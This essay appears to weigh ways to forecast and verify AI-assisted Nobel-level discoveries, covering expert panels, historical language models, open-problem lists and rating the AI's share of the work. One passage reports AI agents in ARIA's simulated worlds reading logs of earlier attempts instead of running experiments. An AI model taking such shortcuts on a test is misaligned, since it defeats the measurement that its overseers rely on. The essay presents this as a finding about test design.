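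In *Why so few Nobel Prizes for cancer researchers?* (2021), Hansson, Padrini and colleagues counted only 11 people who had won a Nobel Prize for discoveries directly related to cancer. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that Nobel laureates in medicine were more likely than Lasker winners to study cell biology and genetics, and less likely to study pharmacology, cardiovascular medicine or surgery.

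A proxy that reflects the committee's preferences is more useful for forecasting an AI-assisted prize. If the committee seldom honours heart research, an AI-assisted discovery about heart disease is less likely to win, and a proxy that ignored this would overestimate its chances.

The same preferences cause errors in judging whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery. Akira Endo discovered the first statin, won a Lasker, and died in 2024 without a Nobel. Statins lower cholesterol and have prevented a great many heart attacks, but anyone who used the Nobel committee's choices as the standard would have to say they were not important enough. The clinical Lasker is a better guide in such cases, and the Breakthrough Prize for mathematics covers a field that has no Nobel. Where no suitable award exists, experts could vote instead.

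The committees' preferences also change. In 2018 Szell and colleagues listed quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, alongside AI among the subjects that had not yet won a Nobel. The Academy honoured quantum dots in 2023 and neural networks in 2024. A model trained on the prizes up to 2017 would probably have given both low scores. A discovery made in 2027 may not win a prize until the 2050s, when different people will sit on the committees, and today's proxies can't predict those people's preferences.

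## Expert panels and purpose-built tests of Nobel-level work

Scientists can judge whether a discovery is as important as those that win Nobel Prizes, without waiting for an award. Forecasters interested mainly in AI's capabilities can also test whether a system rediscovers a great theory, or count how many famous open problems it solves.

### Comparing a discovery with past prizes

In 2018 the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, to find out whether the quality of the discoveries had changed over the decades. A physicist might have been asked whether the discovery of the neutron contributed more to scientific understanding than the discovery of the cosmic microwave background (the radiation left over from the Big Bang). According to Nanopolitan (2018), a blog that quotes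 their article in The Atlantic, 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs, about 15 each.

Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade beat one from another decade. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018) reports that the physicists preferred work from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new, and rated every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s lower. The results for chemistry and medicine, which Clancy also discusses in *Science is getting harder*, show no such decline. The survey left out later work because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won by then, according to Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018).

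Nobody seems to have used such a survey to place a new discovery, but the method would need only a small extension. Each discovery would get a score, and the chance that a judge prefers discovery A to discovery B would be

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the scores that best fit all the judges' choices. Two discoveries with equal scores each win half the time, and one that scores a point less than its rival wins 27% of the time. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

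Organisers could have scientists compare 20 prizes given between 2000 and 2020 with one another. They would then add the new discovery to the comparison and call it Nobel-level if it scored higher than the weakest five. Requiring it to beat the median prize would be too strict, because half of the prizewinning discoveries would fail. The choice of reference prizes also matters, since hardly any recent physics would pass if compared with prizes from the 1920s.

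If 30 scientists each compared the new discovery with ten prizes, a simple calculation from the 300 choices would put the margin of error on its share of wins at about plus or minus six percentage points. The true margin would be wider, because one scientist's ten choices are not independent.

Hindsight makes the comparison unfair to new work. A physicist who judges the neutron, discovered in 1932, knows about nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but nobody can know what a discovery from 2027 will lead to. When Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun published the first microRNA in 1993, it looked like a peculiarity of one species of worm. Ruvkun's group didn't report one that many other animals share until 2000, so judges in 1996 would probably have put microRNA near the bottom of the scale. Organisers could describe each past discovery as it looked three years after publication, but the judges would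 still remember what happened next.

Judges may also score a discovery higher or lower because an AI helped to make it. To prevent this, organisers could describe every discovery in the same half-page format, without names, dates or methods. That would work for an obscure result in chemistry, but biologists would recognise AlphaFold from any description of what it does. In such cases organisers could at least measure the bias by mentioning the AI in the description for only half of the judges and comparing the two groups' scores.

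### A panel named in advance

A survey of this kind needs many judges. Some people who write forecasting questions suggest instead a resolution council, a small panel that decides questions for which no official result exists. The organiser names the members before the discovery happens, because anyone choosing them afterwards would know how each was likely to vote.

A panel on a chemistry discovery should consist mostly of chemists who don't work for an AI company, own shares in one or have a research contract with one. It also needs a few reserves, because members may die, retire or turn out to have worked on the discovery.

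The number of votes required has a large effect. Suppose that a panel has nine members who decide independently, and that each approves a Nobel-level discovery 70% of the time and a lesser one 30% of the time:

| Votes required | Chance that a Nobel-level discovery passes | Chance that a lesser one passes | Chance that at least one of 20 lesser ones passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% | 88% |
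| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% | 8% |

A simple majority looks accurate if the panel considers only one discovery. But a forecast that AI will make at least one Nobel-level discovery is counted as correct as soon as the panel approves any candidate, so each extra candidate adds another chance of a wrong approval. With 20 candidates and a simple majority, the forecast would probably be counted as correct even if AI had made no Nobel-level discovery. The organiser should therefore limit the number of candidates as well as raise the threshold. Real panels would also do worse than the table implies, because their members read the same journals and share some mistakes.

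Stefan Hell's view of discovery is a good argument for a waiting period. He told Grove that some people have come very close to a Nobel-winning discovery without recognising its importance. He compared them to the Vikings, who reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus and reported what they had found without changing the world. A panel that votes in the month of publication can judge what an AI found but can't know whether anyone will use it. After two or three years, other laboratories will have tried to repeat the work, and some will have built on it.

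The waiting period would also show who recognised the importance of an AI's result. If the panel is the first to notice what the result is good for, the panel has done part of what Hell thinks a discoverer must do.

Panel members will often disagree, and an organiser can reflect this in the Brier score by using the share of members who voted yes as the outcome. A forecast of 80% would then score 0.06 if five of nine members approved and 0.02 if six did. If the outcome were instead a simple yes or no, with six votes needed for a yes, the same forecast would score 0.64 with five votes and 0.04 with six, so a single member's vote would decide whether it looked terrible or excellent. The drawback of using the share is that people would be forecasting how the panel will divide, which is a slightly different question.

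The closest thing to a trial comes from mathematics. The research group Epoch AI keeps a set of unsolved problems for AI systems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), mathematicians, chiefly an editorial board, sorted the problems into tiers of significance. They judged each answer's importance before anyone had found it, so who or what found it could not have influenced them. A science panel could do the same only for discoveries that somebody had already thought to look for.

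### Rediscovering general relativity

According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training an AI only on what was known up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive a breakthrough like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis means this as a test of whether an AI has the full range of human abilities, but it would also suit forecasts of Nobel-level capability, which seldom name a test. It would need no expert panel or waiting period, because physicists already agree on how important general relativity is and could check a correct derivation within days.

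Several groups have trained language models entirely on old texts, though not for this purpose. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others on multiple-choice questions from school science exams, where guessing gets about 25%:

| Model | Latest texts | Size (billions of parameters) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
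|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

A system that barely beats guessing on school science won't derive general relativity. Part of the gap between TypewriterLM and modern models comes from the modern wording of the questions. When the researchers rewrote a separate test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM did better and the modern models did worse. But the main obstacle is a shortage of text. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Talkie had 260 billion, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which is still very little by modern standards, and the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed.

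The surviving text is also poorly suited to this test. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library, and Royal Society papers make up 0.13%. The collection is in English, but Einstein read and wrote mainly in German, and Italian and German mathematicians had developed the geometry he needed. None of the three historical models has the right cutoff date either. GPT-1900's texts end before special relativity, the 1905 theory that Einstein extended into general relativity, while Talkie's run to 1930, when general relativity was already famous.

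A larger model with the right cutoff would face leakage, where later knowledge gets into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, whose texts are supposed to end in 1930, correctly named who was US president in 1936. They traced two of TypewriterLM's own leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 but continued long afterwards. The filter let the later volumes through because the library's records dated each series by its first year.

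They then asked the models about 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of up to 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, or about seven events. But the same version showed knowledge of only 20% of the events before its cutoff, which its training was supposed to cover. If it recalls leaked facts as badly as legitimate ones, its training texts contain about five times as many leaks as the test found. A better model would recall more of them, and a single misdated physics textbook would be enough to spoil Hassabis's test.

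Leaks can also come from the developers' tools. Modern AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers used older software. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also leak modern knowledge, because developers usually train it on answers written by a modern AI. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers made from the words of the old documents, plus a few grammatical words.

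Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at identifying which of several given answers fitted the period, but modern commercial models were much better at writing their own answers. For now, anyone running Hassabis's test has to choose between a historical model that is too weak for it and a modern one whose training data includes the answer.

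Two other kinds of test try to avoid this problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark ideas as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model would have to work out the solution instead of recalling it. A strong model might still recognise the idea. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for ambitious research, put AI agents in simulated worlds with invented laws of nature that could not be found in any textbook. Information still leaked, because agents that could see the logs of earlier attempts sometimes read them instead of running experiments.

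In one of its tests, ARIA counts the best of three runs in each world. This is a reasonable way to find out what a system can do, but it overstates how reliably the system succeeds. A system that finds the law in 30% of its runs would find it at least once in three runs in about 66% of worlds (1 − 0.7³).

Even a model that derived general relativity without any leaks would not have done everything Einstein did, because the organisers would have told it to work on gravity. In 1911 physicists were also working on atoms, radioactivity and the strange behaviour of light, and few thought Newton's theory of gravity urgently needed replacing. An earlier AI system, built by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, recovered all 100 equations they took from a famous physics textbook, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?*. But the researchers had generated the data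 from the equations, so each dataset was certain to contain a law worth finding.

Omar Yaghi expects that asking the right question will become much harder than finding the answer. Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize, told Grove that big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something unexpected. A test with a known answer can't measure how well a system chooses questions or recognises the importance of an unexpected result. It can measure whether the system recognises its own best idea, but only if the examiners accept a single answer. If the system could submit a thousand theories, the examiners could pick out the right one for it because they already know the answer.

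### Lists of open problems

Testing AI on open problems avoids leakage entirely, since nobody knows the answers. AI systems have been solving open problems in mathematics unusually fast. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record was four in a year. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that half of all notable conjectures remain unproved for about a century. At that pace, one problem on a list of 100 would be solved every 17 months.

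If a list of problems is fixed and dated in advance, no one can add a problem because an AI has just solved it, and readers can see how many the AI failed to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000, so the success rate was about 9%. By OpenAI's own count, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and prove special cases of another 27%. A forecast that AI would solve 300 of them would therefore be right only if special cases count, which raises the total from about 234 to about 335.

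Compiling a list of problems takes more care than it seems to. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems that Paul Erdős posed, and had to work out what Erdős meant where the wording was unclear. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list.

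Someone must also decide which problems are important enough. OpenAI's papers cover 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A forecaster could therefore count at least three, 90 or 372 great results in the same release, depending on where they draw the line.

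ProofAtlas ranks its problems much as Collison and Nielsen compared discoveries, but with language models as judges. The judges compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. Using language models makes it practical to rank 1,273 problems, but according to the site, the result is not an expert consensus. AI companies' models are among the judges, so a company could in theory train its model to favor problems the company expects to solve. The site also publishes new editions, so forecasters should name the one they use.

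Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a published list of problems "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can now paste a problem into an AI system and wait an hour or two. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, so a company can afford to try every problem on a list. Its success rate would then be weak evidence of how well its AI would do on problems that nobody had thought to write down.

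Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worries that the supply of good problems is running out. Anyone can invent a new one, such as finding a digit of pi that no one has computed, but Tao (2026) argues that most of these are no substitute for good ones. If AI kept solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, only about 15 of djbinder's 100 would still be open at the end of 2028. The pace will probably slow as the easier ones are solved, but anyone writing a question about the list should still expect it to run short of open problems.

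Physics, chemistry and medicine could have similar lists, with entries such as these:

- Physics: identify what dark matter consists of, with a detection that a second experiment confirms.
- Chemistry: make ammonia from air at room temperature more cheaply than factories do now.
- Medicine: find a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease from getting worse, as shown by two large trials.

Each entry has to specify the evidence it requires, because results outside mathematics have no proof that a computer can check. A drug that succeeds in one trial can fail in the next, whereas a proved theorem, as djbinder notes, stays proved. Confirmation also takes years, so AI systems couldn't work through such a list as quickly as they have in mathematics.

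Agreeing on which problems to list might be difficult, especially in biology. Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent years talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* that their language, incentives and training seem completely disconnected from those of mathematicians. Many biologists would probably object that a list of precisely worded problems leaves out most of their work.

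Schindler's count of physics prizes supports that objection. A list of predictions to confirm could have included the 14 discoveries that theorists had predicted, but not the other 19, which nobody expected. In chemistry and medicine, a list would at least have included protein folding and optogenetics, since scientists had posed both problems decades earlier. Lists would therefore leave out many Nobel-level discoveries, including most of the surprises. But solving a major problem on a list would be strong evidence of a Nobel-level discovery if experts had agreed beforehand that the problem was important.

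### The AI's share of the work

None of these methods shows how much the AI contributed to a discovery. A panel should judge that separately from the discovery's importance. Otherwise, its members could easily mark a result down because an AI made it, or exaggerate the AI's part because the result is spectacular. Leech and colleagues rate similar qualities separately. OpenAI's most famous result in October was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Leech and colleagues rated its significance as unprecedented, but quoted a much less favourable opinion of its originality.

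A simple scale for the AI's share could have five levels:

| Level | What the AI did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing, or routine help such as searching the literature | much of today's research |
| 1 | calculations or analysis that people had designed | software that sorts a telescope's images |
| 2 | a decisive step, which people recognised and developed | ChatGPT's suggestions for Yaghi's crystal |
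| 3 | the central idea and most of the work, on a question that people chose | AlphaEvolve's faster method of multiplying matrices |
| 4 | the choice of question as well | the goal of Kitano's challenge |

State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improved on a 56-year-old record. People chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the answers, so State of AI does not count it as a discovery that an AI made from start to finish. Epoch AI has a less strict rule, which counts a problem as solved by AI if the core ideas are unambiguously the AI's, even though mathematicians chose the problem. Epoch AI's rule corresponds to level 3, while State of AI's is close to level 4 but lets people choose the broad subject.

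The level depends on what counts as the discovery. AlphaFold2 is at level 3 if the discovery is the protein shapes, but level 0 if it is the method. The panel should therefore write down the discovery in one sentence before discussing the AI's share.

Sometimes even the discoverers can't tell how much the AI contributed. Epoch AI refused to credit AI with one solution whose discoverers said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". A panel could likewise choose the lower level when in doubt. This would undercount the AI's contributions, but the opposite rule would let a company claim credit for any work that used its system.

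The panel also needs records of the AI's work. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the model received on the other 362. A forecaster can require dated logs and count the share as zero if nobody supplies them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but has no rule for proofs made with AI. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules predate AI, and it has not decided who should get the money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

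### Clark's forecast as a question for 2030

A version of Clark's April 2027 forecast that a panel could settle by the middle of 2030 might ask: "Did humans and an AI system make a Nobel-level discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine by 30 April 2027?" It would have these rules:

- Date: dated records show that the team had the result between 20 May 2026, the day of Clark's lecture, and 30 April 2027. The team publishes it by the end of 2027.
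- Field: the result belongs to one of the three science prizes. A theorem counts only if it explains something in nature.
- Candidates: in January 2030, three scientists choose at most five discoveries in which an AI seems to have played a large part. They add five others from the same period in which it did not.
- Panel: by 31 March 2027, the organiser names nine researchers and three reserves in each field. None of them may have a financial interest in an AI company.
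- Threshold: by 30 June 2030, at least six of the nine in the relevant field judge the discovery more important than the weakest quarter of that field's prizes from 2000 to 2020. They vote in secret, on descriptions that leave out names and methods.
- The AI's share: three other people examine the logs of every AI candidate that passes. At least two must put the AI's part at level 2 or higher.

The answer is yes if at least one candidate meets all these conditions, and no otherwise.

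Without the five extra discoveries, the panel would know that every candidate involved an AI. Level 2 fits Clark's wording, which describes a team of humans and an AI but doesn't require the AI to have had the central idea. With five AI candidates, six votes and the error rates assumed earlier, there is a 12% chance that at least one passes when none deserves to. A single Nobel-level discovery has a 73% chance of passing.

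The rewritten forecast no longer requires an actual Nobel Prize. Nine researchers would guess what the Academy or Karolinska might value, and their approval would not make either more likely to award a prize. Even if they judged a discovery's importance correctly, perhaps one worthy discovery in four never wins. The rewrite also gives Clark eleven months instead of one, which is probably closer to what Clark meant but makes the forecast easier to fulfil.

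The panel's biggest weakness is that it can miss discoveries whose importance takes more than three years to show. It would probably have rejected microRNA, and a drug discovered in early 2027 would still be in trials when the panel voted. Most recent Nobel Prizes went to work more than ten years old, and much of that work might have failed such a vote. A yes in 2030 would therefore be much stronger evidence than a no. If the panel rejected a discovery from April 2027 and the Academy honoured it in 2050, Clark would have been right, but everyone who bet on Clark's side of the rewritten question would have lost.
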